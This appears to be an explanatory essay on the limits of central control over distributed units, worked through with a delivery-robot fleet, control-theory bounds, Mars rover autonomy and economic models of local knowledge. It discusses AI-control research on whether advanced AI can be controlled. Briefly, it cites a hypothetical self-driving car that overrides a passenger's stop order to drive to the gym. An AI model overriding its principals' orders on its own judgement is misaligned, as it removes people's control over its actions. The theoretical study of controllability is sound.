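# Can a central AI system fully control its distributed parts?

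## What full control of distributed units would require

In a centrally controlled distributed system, one decision-maker directs many separate machines or programs, each sensing and acting in its own location. Warehouse robots, drone fleets and groups of software agents can all be controlled this way. The decision-maker may be an AI model, an ordinary program or a team of human dispatchers. How fully it can control its parts depends a good deal on the definition of "control", which differs among engineers, management theorists and AI-safety researchers.

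Suppose a delivery company runs 10,000 robots that carry parcels along a city's pavements, and one dispatch centre directs them all. The dispatch centre is the *centre*, the system that issues orders. Each robot is a *unit*, which has its own cameras, motors and computer and can receive orders. The mobile network is the *link*, which carries orders to the robots and reports of what they have detected or done back to the centre.

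*Information locality* means that information arises at a particular place and takes time and network capacity to move anywhere else. When robot 4,117 reaches a flooded kerb, for example, its camera picks up the water, but the dispatch centre has no record of it until the robot's data arrives over the network.

*Trust* means acting on a message, or relying on a unit, without checking it independently. *Compliance* means doing what a genuine order says. The two are distinct. A robot that unlocks its lid on a thief's forged order has trusted the message but has not complied, because the centre gave no such order. A robot that verifies a genuine order to move, but stays put because its collision software overrides the order, has neither trusted the order nor complied with it. The centre can also trust a robot, as when it accepts the robot's report of a delivery without asking for a photograph.

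### Defining control

In *Limits to Control*, Remmelt says that system A controls system B when A can influence B to achieve the states that A wants. This is the reference page for a small research field of the same name, which looks for fundamental limits to controlling fully autonomous AI. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, an earlier version of the page, credits the wording to Brcic and Yampolskiy's *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of theorems about what AI systems cannot do.

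Let *S* be the set of all possible states of the world, and let *D* be the subset that the centre would accept. The centre controls the fleet with respect to *D* if it can influence the fleet so that the world ends up in *D*. *D* can be loose (all of today's parcels are delivered and nobody is hurt) or very tight (robot 4,117 is stationary at the north corner at 14:03).

This leaves open which *D*, in what circumstances, how reliably and how soon. Full control requires the most demanding answer to each of these questions. The centre has *full control* of a unit if, in every situation, it can bring about any behaviour the unit is physically capable of, when it matters. It has full control of the fleet if that holds for all 10,000 robots. The definition includes only physically possible behaviour because a robot without legs being unable to climb stairs is not a failure of command.

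"When it matters" needs some justification, since the original definition doesn't mention timing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper about who is in a position to stop a frontier AI project, counts something as control only if people can use it "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Likewise, a central system controls a robot rolling towards a kerb only if it can intervene in time to change what happens. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) similarly defines control as acting before or during operation, and treats reviewing what has already happened as oversight. A dispatcher who reads last night's logs is overseeing the fleet. She may learn a great deal from them, but she can no longer prevent the collisions they record.

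### Actions, outcomes and odds

Full control, so defined, is control of every action, but most delivery companies just want parcels to arrive. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control by outcome, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One of their examples is a delivery company that sets routes for its trucks, gives the drivers constraints and perhaps a bonus for hitting a target, and leaves the driving to them. They add that a loss of control at a low level need not mean a loss at a higher one. If the robot company is content with 95 per cent of parcels on time, and each robot carries one parcel, 500 of its 10,000 robots can go astray and the company still achieves its goal, whereas control of every action would require that none did.

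Direct control of every robot's wheels would not guarantee the intended result for the group either. If each robot takes its own shortest route, several hundred may meet on the same footbridge. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (Giusti, 2023) explains that a large group's behaviour depends on both the individuals and their interactions, and that engineers still lack a comprehensive method for deriving rules for individuals from a desired group behaviour. Solutions exist mainly for specific cases, such as Giusti's work on swarms that arrange themselves into geometric patterns.

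The essay *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* uses the same contrast to make a pessimistic argument. A puppet-master directs its robots and factories like pieces in a strategy game. The essay argues that a self-sufficient artificial general intelligence could not do this, because it could only nudge a system too complex to predict, and its models would fail in ways that no update could fix. That conclusion seems too hasty. Engineers who cannot forecast next month's weather still put up buildings that withstand it, because the range of likely weather is limited even when the sequence does not repeat. A parcel fleet is also much more predictable than a self-sustaining machine ecosystem. But the essay is right that controlling the parts is different from controlling the result.

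Definitions of full control also differ in how much certainty they require. A centre can be very likely to get the intended effect from any given order and still have almost no chance of a day without failures. Suppose each of 10,000 robots receives 100 orders a day, and 99.999 per cent of those million orders have the intended effect. That is very reliable by ordinary standards, but it still means ten failures a day on average. If failures are independent, a day with none comes about once in sixty years. They may well not be independent, since one bad software update can produce a thousand failures in an afternoon and none for months afterwards.

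Whether that is a problem depends on the stakes. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and that partial safety does not count as safety where human extinction is possible. Chin and colleagues let the required reliability depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. Their standard is plainly better for parcels, and Yampolskiy's argument does not contradict this, since it deals with self-improving superintelligence.

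Control can be external to a unit or built into it. External control works through orders and checks. Built-in control works through goals or rules that the unit carries itself, so a robot whose software caps its speed at walking pace needs no order to slow down. Yampolskiy divides methods for controlling AI in roughly the same way. "Capability control" restricts what a system can do, by confinement, off switches or trip wires, while "motivational control" means designing the system so that it does not aim at harm. Built-in control still depends on external control, since somebody has to write the speed cap, install it and correct it when it is wrong. Horizon Omega similarly says that even alignment, the attempt to give AI systems acceptable goals, relies on control.

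Full control, as defined above, depends on what the centre can make its units do at will, so built-in rules can reduce it. If the centre cannot lift the speed cap, it cannot make the robot move as fast as it physically could, though the company may welcome that limit.

### The six conditions

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of three functions, sensing, decision-making and intervention, that repeats until the goal is met. A thermostat in the same room as its heater needs little more description than that. When the unit is a robot across town, intervention breaks into several steps, any of which can go wrong separately, and sensing has to happen again after the order as well as before it. For one order to one unit, this gives six conditions:

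1. The centre learns the unit's situation.
2. The centre chooses the right order in time.
3. The order reaches the unit.
4. The unit recognises the order as genuine.
5. The unit obeys it.
6. The centre can check that the unit carried it out.

Robot 4,117 is heading down a street where a water main has burst. To meet the first condition, its camera must detect the water and its report must reach dispatch. Control requires this information. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a result from control theory that nobody can control a system's inner state without being able to infer that state from the system's inputs and outputs. However, Chin and colleagues note that in almost all scenarios sensing gives only a partial impression of the environment, and the goal determines which part is worth having.

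Dispatch then has to choose an order. Chin and colleagues invoke the Good Regulator Theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, to argue that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it manipulates. Brcic and Yampolskiy read the theorem more narrowly, as a statement about optimal regulators, so a regulator that is merely good enough may not need as good a model. That helps less with full control, which requires the right order in every situation. Dispatch also needs a large enough range of possible orders, which Ashby called requisite variety. If the safe move is to reverse two metres and wait, dispatch can't order it when the only orders available are "go", "stop" and "return to depot".

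The third condition depends on the network. The fourth requires authentication, a check of who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. If a company's robots acted on any order they received, anyone with a suitable transmitter could also control them. The fifth condition, compliance, can fail because of a software fault, tampering, or a safety rule in the robot that overrides the order.

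The sixth condition, confirming that the order was carried out, is needed because orders come in sequence. For a single order, the first five would be enough, since robot 4,117 can turn round without anybody confirming it. But if dispatch cannot tell whether the robot turned round, it does not know the situation that the next order must fit, and the first condition fails for that order. Manheim and Homewood take the same requirement from early control theory, in which controllability relies on a known system and sufficient feedback.

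### The argument, premise by premise

Full control needs all six conditions, for every unit, in every situation. Each of the six can fail. So nothing guarantees full control.

The first premise more or less follows from the definitions. The centre could occasionally hit on the right order by luck without meeting the first condition, but that would not amount to an ability. Chin and colleagues likewise do not count reliability that comes from chance alone as control.

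The second premise requires only that each condition can fail in at least one way, and examples are easy to find: mud on a camera, a slow decision, a tunnel without signal, an expired cryptographic key, a software bug, a lost report. This premise doesn't need deep mathematics, but stronger claims do. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a project proposal from people associated with Limits to Control, acknowledges that nobody has yet formally proved from empirically sound premises that general AI is uncontainable.

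So the argument is sound, but it shows little, because its conclusion depends almost entirely on the words "every" and "always". A passenger lift would fail the same test, since lifts sometimes stick between floors. The argument does not establish how often each condition fails, or whether something short of full control is enough.

On frequency, the chance that one order works is the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

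P(order works) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If each probability is 99.9 per cent, their product is about 99.4 per cent, and about 6,000 of the day's million orders go wrong. If each is 99.9999 per cent, about six go wrong. Neither fleet is under full control, so the argument applies equally to both, but the difference would matter to a company that has to answer for the accidents.

Whether less than full control is enough depends on the job. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in cars, which runs too fast for any human to supervise. Engineers set the permitted limits beforehand and build them into the controller. This works routinely because the task is narrow and the designers can formalise the situations that matter. Conditions on a pavement are much less predictable, though the size of the difference has to be measured.

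### Two hard cases

Full control would require up-to-date information about each unit as well as obedience. Suppose a customer cancels, and dispatch orders a robot to stop at once. The latest position report is four seconds old, so it doesn't show that the robot is now halfway over a tram crossing. The robot verifies the order, stops on the rails and confirms that it has stopped. A tram then hits it, even though it followed the order exactly.

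At the crossing, the centre controlled the action, since it got the behaviour it ordered, but it did not get an intended outcome. An order to clear the rails first would also have been obeyed, but full control requires that the centre be able to choose such an order using the information it has at the time. Similarly, anybody with fingers can physically make the turns that open a combination safe, but most people cannot open it without the combination. This is why the first two conditions belong on the list, and they are the two that failed at the crossing.

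Yampolskiy describes a similar case in which a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car halts immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and stops at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and drives to the gym because it judges that a workout would do the passenger good. At each step, the machine relies more on its own judgement and less on the wording of the order. A robot under implicit control would have complied less strictly and rolled clear of the tram, so the company would have done better at that crossing with somewhat less control over the robot's action.

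In the second case, an ambulance comes along the pavement, and robot 4,117 pulls aside under a rule in its own software before dispatch's order to do so arrives. The outcome matches the order, but the order did not cause it. Chin and colleagues exclude such results by requiring that the goal not be a foregone conclusion. Under this requirement, humanity does not control the sunrise, even though the sun rises reliably.

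That exclusion does not quite settle the matter, because the centre might still have been able to stop the robot from moving. If an order to stay put would have held the robot in place, the centre had external control but did not need to use it. If the robot would have pulled aside anyway, the centre had no external control over that manoeuvre. The company may still have had built-in control, provided that its own engineers wrote the rule and could have written a different one. If the rule came from elsewhere, such as the robot's manufacturer, the robot's action merely matched dispatch's aims.

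In all of these cases, the log would show the same thing: one robot, one ambulance and no delay. A long run of good behaviour across 10,000 robots is therefore evidence that the fleet behaves well, but only weak evidence that anyone controls it. To test for control, the company would have to order the robots to do things that their own rules would not have led them to do, and see whether they comply.

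## How delay and data rate limit a remote controller

Most control works by feedback, the repeating loop of sensing, decision and intervention that Chin and colleagues describe. In its simplest form, each correction depends on the gap between a measurement and a target. For example, a delivery robot might have to keep to the middle of the pavement. If its camera shows it is 10 centimetres too far left, the controller steers it right, checks the new position and corrects again. Control is *closed-loop* if it uses measurements and *open-loop* if it doesn't. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives a throttle and a hand brake as examples of open-loop control. "Steer right for half a second" is also an open-loop order, because it moves the wheels the same way wherever the robot is.

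When a dispatch centre steers robots over a mobile network, each measurement travels to the centre and each correction travels back, so the quality of control depends on the network's data rate and delay. Several theorems give minimum requirements for such a controller. For a fleet of delivery robots, the required data rate is surprisingly low, and delay is the bigger problem.

### Enough different responses

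Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, is that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that require different ones.

Under the same law, if no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, then *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* different outcomes, however the controller chooses its responses. With twelve possible disturbances and three possible orders, the fleet could end up in any of at least four conditions, although the company presumably wants only one.

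That assumption often fails, which helps the controller, because one order can suit several disturbances. "Stop" is the right order whether the obstacle is a dog, a child or an open manhole, so for this purpose they count as one disturbance. Satisfying the law is also necessary for control but not sufficient, because a dispatcher may have the right order available and still not know which disturbance she is facing.

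If each of 10,000 robots may need any one of eight orders, Ashby's law requires the centre to have 8^10,000 possible combinations available, a number with about 9,000 digits. The centre can send any of these combinations without storing a list of them, using three bits per robot, or 30,000 bits in all. Choosing a good combination may be very hard when the robots get in each other's way, but Ashby's law concerns only the number of available responses and doesn't account for that difficulty.

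### Information and uncertainty

How much a controller has to know is a separate matter, which Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, treat with the mathematics of communication. They measure uncertainty about a system's state *X* by its entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of state x. A robot that is equally likely to face north or south has one bit of entropy. If the odds are nine to one, it has about 0.47 bits, and if its heading is certain it has none.

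Their main result concerns how much entropy a controller can remove:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

With feedback, a controller can reduce the system's entropy by at most ΔH(open) + I(X;C), where ΔH(open) is the largest reduction any command can achieve without a measurement and I(X;C) is the information the controller has gathered about the state. Each bit of information can therefore add at most one bit to the reduction achieved by the best open-loop control.

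Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a binary digit that the controller can leave alone or flip. The robot with the unknown heading is the same case if the centre can only order it to stay as it is or turn round. If the centre doesn't know the heading, either order leaves north and south equally likely. Once it learns the heading, which takes one bit, it can choose the order that makes the robot face north for certain. If the compass reading is wrong one time in ten, the robot ends up facing south one time in ten, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

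In the proof, a closed-loop controller that has taken its measurement is like an open-loop controller that starts with less uncertainty. Its next action can remove no more uncertainty than the best open-loop action could remove from some starting distribution, and the measurement accounts for any further reduction. Touchette and Lloyd add in the fuller paper that ΔH(open) must be the maximum over all starting distributions, because a measurement changes the distribution the action operates on.

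The open-loop term matters a good deal for a centre with capable units. Some actions bring many different states to the same state, so the centre can order them without knowing the starting state. A robot that has its own compass and can follow the order "face north" will end up facing north whichever way it started, and the centre never needs to know its heading. The robot runs its own feedback loop, but the order is open-loop from the centre's side. The bound therefore does not fix how much a centre must know about its fleet, which depends on what its orders can do.

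It is also only an upper limit, and a badly tuned controller will fall short of it. Suppose a robot is typically 10 centimetres off the middle of the pavement and its sensor is typically off by 10 centimetres too, with both errors following a bell curve. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the robot's position. If the controller corrects by the full reading, it replaces the original error with the sensor's error, and the robot is no better off. If it corrects by half the reading, the robot is typically 7 centimetres off, and the controller has made full use of the half bit. Touchette and Lloyd derive the best correction for the general case, which is smaller when the sensor is noisier.

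They acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee success, and call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control. A robot's state can have zero entropy and still be the wrong one, for example if the robot is certain to end up under a tram. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit that the inequality covers only a single action, but a robot on a pavement needs repeated correction because new uncertainty keeps arising.

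### The data-rate theorem

Suppose each robot's position error doubles at every step unless something corrects it. A robot balancing on two wheels behaves a bit like this, because the further it leans, the faster it falls.

Suppose the centre knows a robot's position to within an interval 10 centimetres wide, and the width doubles with each step. After one step the interval is 20 centimetres wide. A one-bit message, "left half" or "right half", narrows it to 10 again, and the centre can then order a move that centres the interval on the target. The move doesn't shrink the interval, so only the message can narrow it. With less than one bit per step, the interval grows without limit.

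Exactly one bit per step is not enough once there are disturbances. If wind and bumps add 1 centimetre of uncertainty at each step, a 10-centimetre interval doubles to 20 and then widens to 21. A one-bit message halves it to 10.5 centimetres, but after the next step and message it is 11, and it keeps growing. With two bits per step, it settles at half a centimetre. The controller therefore needs more than one bit per step, averaged over many steps.

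The general theorem covers linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the present state, plus the effect of orders and disturbances. The eigenvalues λᵢ of that matrix are the factors by which errors in different directions grow or shrink at each step. An eigenvalue is unstable if its size exceeds 1. The link must carry, in bits per step,

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the unstable eigenvalues.

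Errors that shrink by themselves add nothing to the sum. According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), the earliest results covered one unstable quantity that the controller could observe fully. Tatikonda and Mitter extended the condition to systems with many quantities and bounded disturbances. Nair and Evans showed that it still holds for unbounded disturbances if "stable" means that the average squared error stays finite.

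Real robots are nonlinear. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues find that the lowest feedback rate that will hold a nonlinear system at one point is the same sum, with eigenvalues from a linear approximation around that point. But *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that, for nonlinear systems, staying near a point, staying inside a region and stabilising from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. A feedback rate that keeps a robot upright may therefore be too low to recover it after it has been knocked sideways.

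A noisy link also needs more than a sufficient average data rate. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, replace ordinary capacity with "anytime capacity", which requires the probability that the receiver is still wrong about a bit to fall fast enough as the bit gets older. The error from an undetected mistake about a robot's position keeps growing, so the receiver has to correct the mistake before the error becomes too large.

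The delivery fleet, though, needs only a low data rate. Each robot has one unstable eigenvalue of size 2, and log₂ 2 is 1, so each needs just over one bit per step. At ten steps a second, 10,000 robots need just over 100,000 bits a second in total, less than a typical music stream uses.

The theorem gives the minimum rate for stability, and a working system would need more. *Feedback control under data rate constraints* (Zampieri and colleagues, 2007) describes how the required rate trades off against other goals, such as keeping the remaining error small. If every measurement travels as its own internet packet, with at least 28 bytes of addressing, the addressing alone adds about 22 million bits a second across the fleet. If the robots have to send video so that the centre can work out the position errors itself, at perhaps 2 million bits a second each, the total rises to 20 billion bits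 a second. An ordinary data centre could handle the packets easily and the video at some expense, so capacity alone does not rule out central control of this fleet.

### Adding the delay

Now suppose the centre's correction reaches the robot's wheels 300 milliseconds after the robot takes a measurement. That is three steps, so the error doubles three times. A robot that was 2 centimetres off target when it took the measurement is 16 centimetres off when the correction arrives.

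A naive centre would order a correction of 2 centimetres and leave 14. A better one would order 16, since it knows how errors grow and remembers its own earlier orders. On paper, then, a fixed and known delay does not make the robot impossible to stabilise. The damage comes from what the centre cannot calculate. Let *m* be the error in the measurement and *w* the largest push that wind or a bump can give the robot in one step. By the time the correction arrives, the measurement error has grown to 8*m*, and the pushes during the three steps have grown to 4*w*, 2*w* and *w*. In the worst case the robot is still off target by

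8m + 7w.

If *m* and *w* are both 1 centimetre, that comes to 15 centimetres. A computer on the robot that corrects after one step would leave at most 2*m* + *w*, or 3 centimetres. With a kerb 10 centimetres away, only the remotely steered robot could fall into the road.

The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the time an error takes to double. If the delay is τ and the doubling time is *T*, the error grows by a factor of 2^(τ/T) before any correction can take effect. The table compares an onboard computer, the dispatch centre and a controller with a 25-minute round trip, roughly the average for Mars.

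| Error doubles every | Growth in 10 ms (on board) | Growth in 300 ms (dispatch) | Growth in 25 min (Mars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 7% | 8-fold | 2^15,000-fold |
| 1 second | 0.7% | 23% | 2^1,500-fold |
| 10 minutes | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 5.7-fold |
| 1 day | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1.2% |

This is why fast control loops usually run on the unit and slow ones in the centre. Balance and steering belong on the robot. Routes can come from dispatch, because dispatch tracks the whole fleet and a traffic jam that doubles in ten minutes hardly changes in 300 milliseconds. The centre sends a path, and the robot's own computer keeps the robot on it. A unit that can stop safely can also leave some urgent problems to the centre, because stopping gives it time to wait, as robotaxis do when they need remote help.

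However, the 300-millisecond delay can be reduced. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so within one city nearly all of the delay comes from the network equipment and the computers. If the company put servers in each neighbourhood and cut the round trip to 20 milliseconds, the fastest errors in the table would grow by 15 per cent before a correction arrived, and the company could probably steer the wheels remotely. For a city fleet, delay is a strong reason to put the fast loops on the robots, but it doesn't prove that central steering is impossible.

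### Driving on Mars

Spending more money cannot shorten the time a radio signal takes to reach Mars. The planet is 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates NASA's rovers. A signal takes about 12.5 minutes to cover that distance one way, and the time ranges from about 3 to about 22 minutes as the planets move. JPL rules out steering a rover in real time because of this delay.

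Perseverance is slow, but still too fast for a driver on Earth to steer in real time. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). At that average speed, it covers about 20 metres while a picture travels to Earth and another 20 while an order travels back. If the picture showed a boulder 10 metres ahead, the rover would reach the boulder about six minutes before the driver saw the picture.

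So the Perseverance rover finds its own way around boulders. Its navigation software, AutoNav, photographs the terrain during a drive, builds a three-dimensional map of the hazards and plots a course through them. Perseverance has used AutoNav for about 90 per cent of the distance it has driven, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026). The software checks about 1,700 possible paths before each manoeuvre, according to Clubic's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*. A recent update also lets the rover work out where it is at the end of a drive by comparing its own pictures with images from orbit. This allows longer drives without human help, according to Verma's *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026).

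People on Earth still make the slower decisions: where the rover should go and what risks it may take. According to Verma, the team ran thousands of simulations before raising the permitted tilt to 24 degrees and reducing the required clearance under the rover to 20 centimetres.

In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude took over part of the planning on Earth. It used orbital images and slope data to plot a route with waypoints, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on one day and 246 metres two days later. The rover still chose its specific path as it drove, as the animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows for the second drive. Using an AI planner did not change the signal delay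 or the division of work between Earth and the rover.

Delay does not force a rover to choose its own path. The earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity faced the same signal times, yet they used a simpler AutoNav for only about 5 per cent of their distance. For Curiosity, Clubic gives 6.2 per cent. For the rest of the distance, human planners picked a route over ground they had already studied, and the rover drove it and waited for the next plan. This works because a parked rover is stable. Its position error does not grow, so it adds nothing to the sum in the data-rate theorem, and the rover can wait all night for instructions. A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot wait. The descent takes about seven minutes, so on average it is over before Earth receives the signal that it has begun.

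Waiting for instructions from Earth slows a rover down. According to Clubic, JPL estimated that Perseverance's 2023 crossing of a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak would have taken three times as long if human operators had planned all of it. Perseverance's distance record is weaker evidence. On 11 October 2026 it passed Opportunity's record, with 45.22 kilometres after five and a half years, against 45.16 kilometres in almost fifteen. Universe Today rightly calls that comparison unfair, since Opportunity ran on solar power and Perseverance carries a plutonium source.

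### Acting on predictions

A central controller with a good model might seem able to avoid most of these limits. Instead of waiting for a robot to report its position, it could calculate where the robot will be and send the right order in advance.

That is largely correct. The centre that ordered a 16-centimetre correction was already doing it, and so is every team that sends a rover a day's route. Verma mentions that Perseverance's software now includes tables of expected wheel slip, which makes one source of error predictable. In a city, a centre can predict a robot's momentum, the tram timetable and the phases of the traffic lights well enough to act on them in advance.

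The model has to be accurate for as long as the centre relies on it, so a small mistake in the model matters more when the delay is longer. Suppose errors double at each step in the model but actually grow by a factor of 2.1. The true error is 16 per cent larger than predicted after three steps, which is tolerable, but 63 per cent larger after ten.

A better model doesn't help with a true surprise. If something happens after the latest measurement and nothing in the earlier data pointed to it, the centre has zero bits of information about it. The information term in Touchette and Lloyd's inequality is then zero, which leaves the centre with open-loop control. They explain that an open-loop controller knows at most the probability of each state, so it cannot reliably choose the right action for the actual state or compensate in time for new disturbances.

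The straight line across Snowdrift Peak measured 520 metres, but Perseverance drove 759, partly to get around rocks that did not appear in the orbital images the planners had used. A better planner on Earth, human or artificial, could not have mapped those rocks from the same images.

The planners could still expect rocks. A centre that can predict the kind of surprise, but not the time and place, can leave wider margins, order lower speeds, or let the unit decide, as JPL does. Halving a delivery robot's speed from a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second cuts the distance it travels in 300 milliseconds from 42 centimetres to 21.

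The centre sometimes has information about a hazard before a unit can detect it. When one robot reports a flooded street, dispatch can reroute the fifty behind it several minutes before their own cameras could pick up the water. The first robot has no such warning and has to stop based on what its own camera detects.

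## What the units know and the centre does not

Suppose the company's network had no delay and no limit on data rate. Dispatch could still lack knowledge that its robots, or the people around them, have. Some knowledge never gets put into a message, and whoever sends a message may gain by slanting it. Economists studied both problems long before delivery robots existed, mostly in firms and planned economies.

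### Hayek's argument

The classic argument that some knowledge stays local is an attack on central economic planning by Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Good decisions depend on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" as well as on general rules, and this knowledge lies scattered among many people.
2. Those circumstances keep changing, so decisions need constant adjustment.
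3. A central authority works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter.
4. So no single mind can have all the relevant knowledge, and the centre has to leave the decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

Hayek's examples of scattered knowledge include a shipper who fills half-empty cargo ships and a person who knows of an idle machine. A pavement example might be a café owner who knows that a coach party arrives at noon. If local conditions never changed, dispatch could collect everything once and plan for years. The street map changes slowly enough that this nearly works, but people move the chairs outside the café too often.

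Much of the argument depends on the premise about statistics, which is weak for a fleet of robots. A robot can send its whole camera recording, with the place and time attached, so nobody has to average the details away. A stronger version of the premise is that some knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people can use it but struggle to put it into words, as with balancing on a bicycle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) read Hayek this way in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume. But tacit knowledge is less of a barrier between machines. If a robot has learned to compensate for a worn wheel, that knowledge is stored as numbers in its steering program, which the company can copy even if nobody can explain them.

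Hayek also recognised that the person on the spot doesn't know enough either, because a good local decision has to fit in with decisions elsewhere. His solution was prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users cut back without needing to know why. A dispatch centre could similarly announce a "price" for each crowded footbridge and let the robots choose their own routes.

### Recording what used to be local

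Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning more local knowledge into data that can be sent to the centre, and by letting the centre process more of that data at once. AI systems can read old paper records, learn skills from the recordings of whole vehicle fleets, and find patterns that no person had noticed. A local shopkeeper may once have known best which stock was surplus, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that Walmart's headquarters can now know this better because it has detailed sales data from every shop.

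Their model of a firm shows how much the centre's processing capacity matters. Local managers put effort into their own sites, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Let λ be the factor by which that effort becomes more productive when headquarters coordinates the sites, and let α be the share of its uncoordinated value that a manager could get without headquarters. If there are *N* similar sites and headquarters can handle *K* of them, central ownership creates more value whenever

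λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 10,000 sites and α = 0.2, central ownership is better if headquarters can handle a tenth of the sites and coordination makes effort 12 times as productive. If headquarters can handle all of them, 1.2 times is enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better at lower values.

The same model gives Hayek's conclusion when local knowledge cannot leave the manager who has it, and the firm then does better if the manager owns the site. However, this result assumes that the knowledge cannot move, which is the point in dispute. It also depends on incentives. A manager who owns her café keeps some of the benefit of knowing the neighbourhood even if she falls out with headquarters, so she puts more effort into learning about it. The same incentive could apply to a contractor who owns robots, but it hardly applies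 to the robots themselves.

Some firms centralised local decisions well before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. These cases show that a centre can take over decisions that depend on local conditions, but they are weaker evidence that the decisions got better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that the four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, but the increase could have many causes besides better central decisions.

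Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also identify limits to their own argument. People on the spot still read some signals that machines miss, such as a passing expression on a customer's face. AI systems trained on past data can fail in rare situations, where people often generalise better from a few examples. Even a world run entirely by AI would have delays, and no contract or plan could list every contingency. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

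For a robot fleet, rare situations may favour the centre. An event that a single robot meets once in thirty years happens about once a day across a fleet of 10,000, so dispatch soon has plenty of examples of something most of the robots have never met. A robot running the company's standard software doesn't have the advantage that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe in humans.

The centre still lacks any knowledge that no sensor has recorded. For example, a builder may plan to block the pavement at three o'clock, and only he knows this until he starts unloading. Dispatch could ask him, but he might have his own reasons for giving a false time.

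### Reports from an interested party

Suppose a contractor owns the robots, and dispatch sets a time allowance for each trip. Depending on the pavement, a trip needs anything from 0 to 1 hour, with every value equally likely. Only the contractor's robots can tell how much. With too short an allowance the robot rushes and shakes the parcel, and with too long a one it stands idle. If the trip needs *x* and dispatch allows *a*, dispatch's loss is

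(a − x)².

The contractor pays for worn wheels, so it would like the robots to go a little slower. Its ideal allowance is *x* + *b*, and its loss is

(a − x − b)².

The *bias*, *b*, is the gap between what the two sides want, and both know its size. The robots can report anything without penalty, and dispatch cannot check the reports.

This is a simple case of the Crawford–Sobel model. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the informed side in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem stands.

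Let *b* be 0.1, or six minutes. If dispatch believed every figure, the contractor would have its robots add six minutes to each. If dispatch subtracted six to compensate, the contractor would add twelve. Exact reports can't last, because whatever rule dispatch uses to recover the true figure, the contractor gains by sending one that the rule converts to the true figure plus six minutes.

A rough report can keep working if the contractor has no reason to misuse any of the options it offers. Suppose the robots may report only "short trip" or "long trip". Splitting the hour at 30 minutes doesn't work, because dispatch would allow the middle of each range, 15 minutes for a short trip and 45 for a long one. A trip that needs 28 minutes should count as short, but the contractor wants 34 minutes for it, which is closer to 45 than to 15, so the robot would report "long".

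The dividing point *c* has to be where the contractor is indifferent between the two reports. Its ideal allowance there, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two allowances, *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2:

c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ − 2b.

For *b* = 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3, or 18 minutes. Dispatch allows 9 minutes for a short trip and 39 for a long one. For a trip that needs 18 minutes, the contractor wants 24, which is 15 minutes from both allowances. It prefers the shorter allowance for trips under 18 minutes and the longer one for trips over 18, so its reports are true.

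The expected loss follows from the widths of the ranges. Choosing the middle of a range of width *w* gives an average squared error of *w*²/12, and the trip falls in that range with probability *w*. The total is

(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031,

which corresponds to a typical error of about 10.5 minutes.

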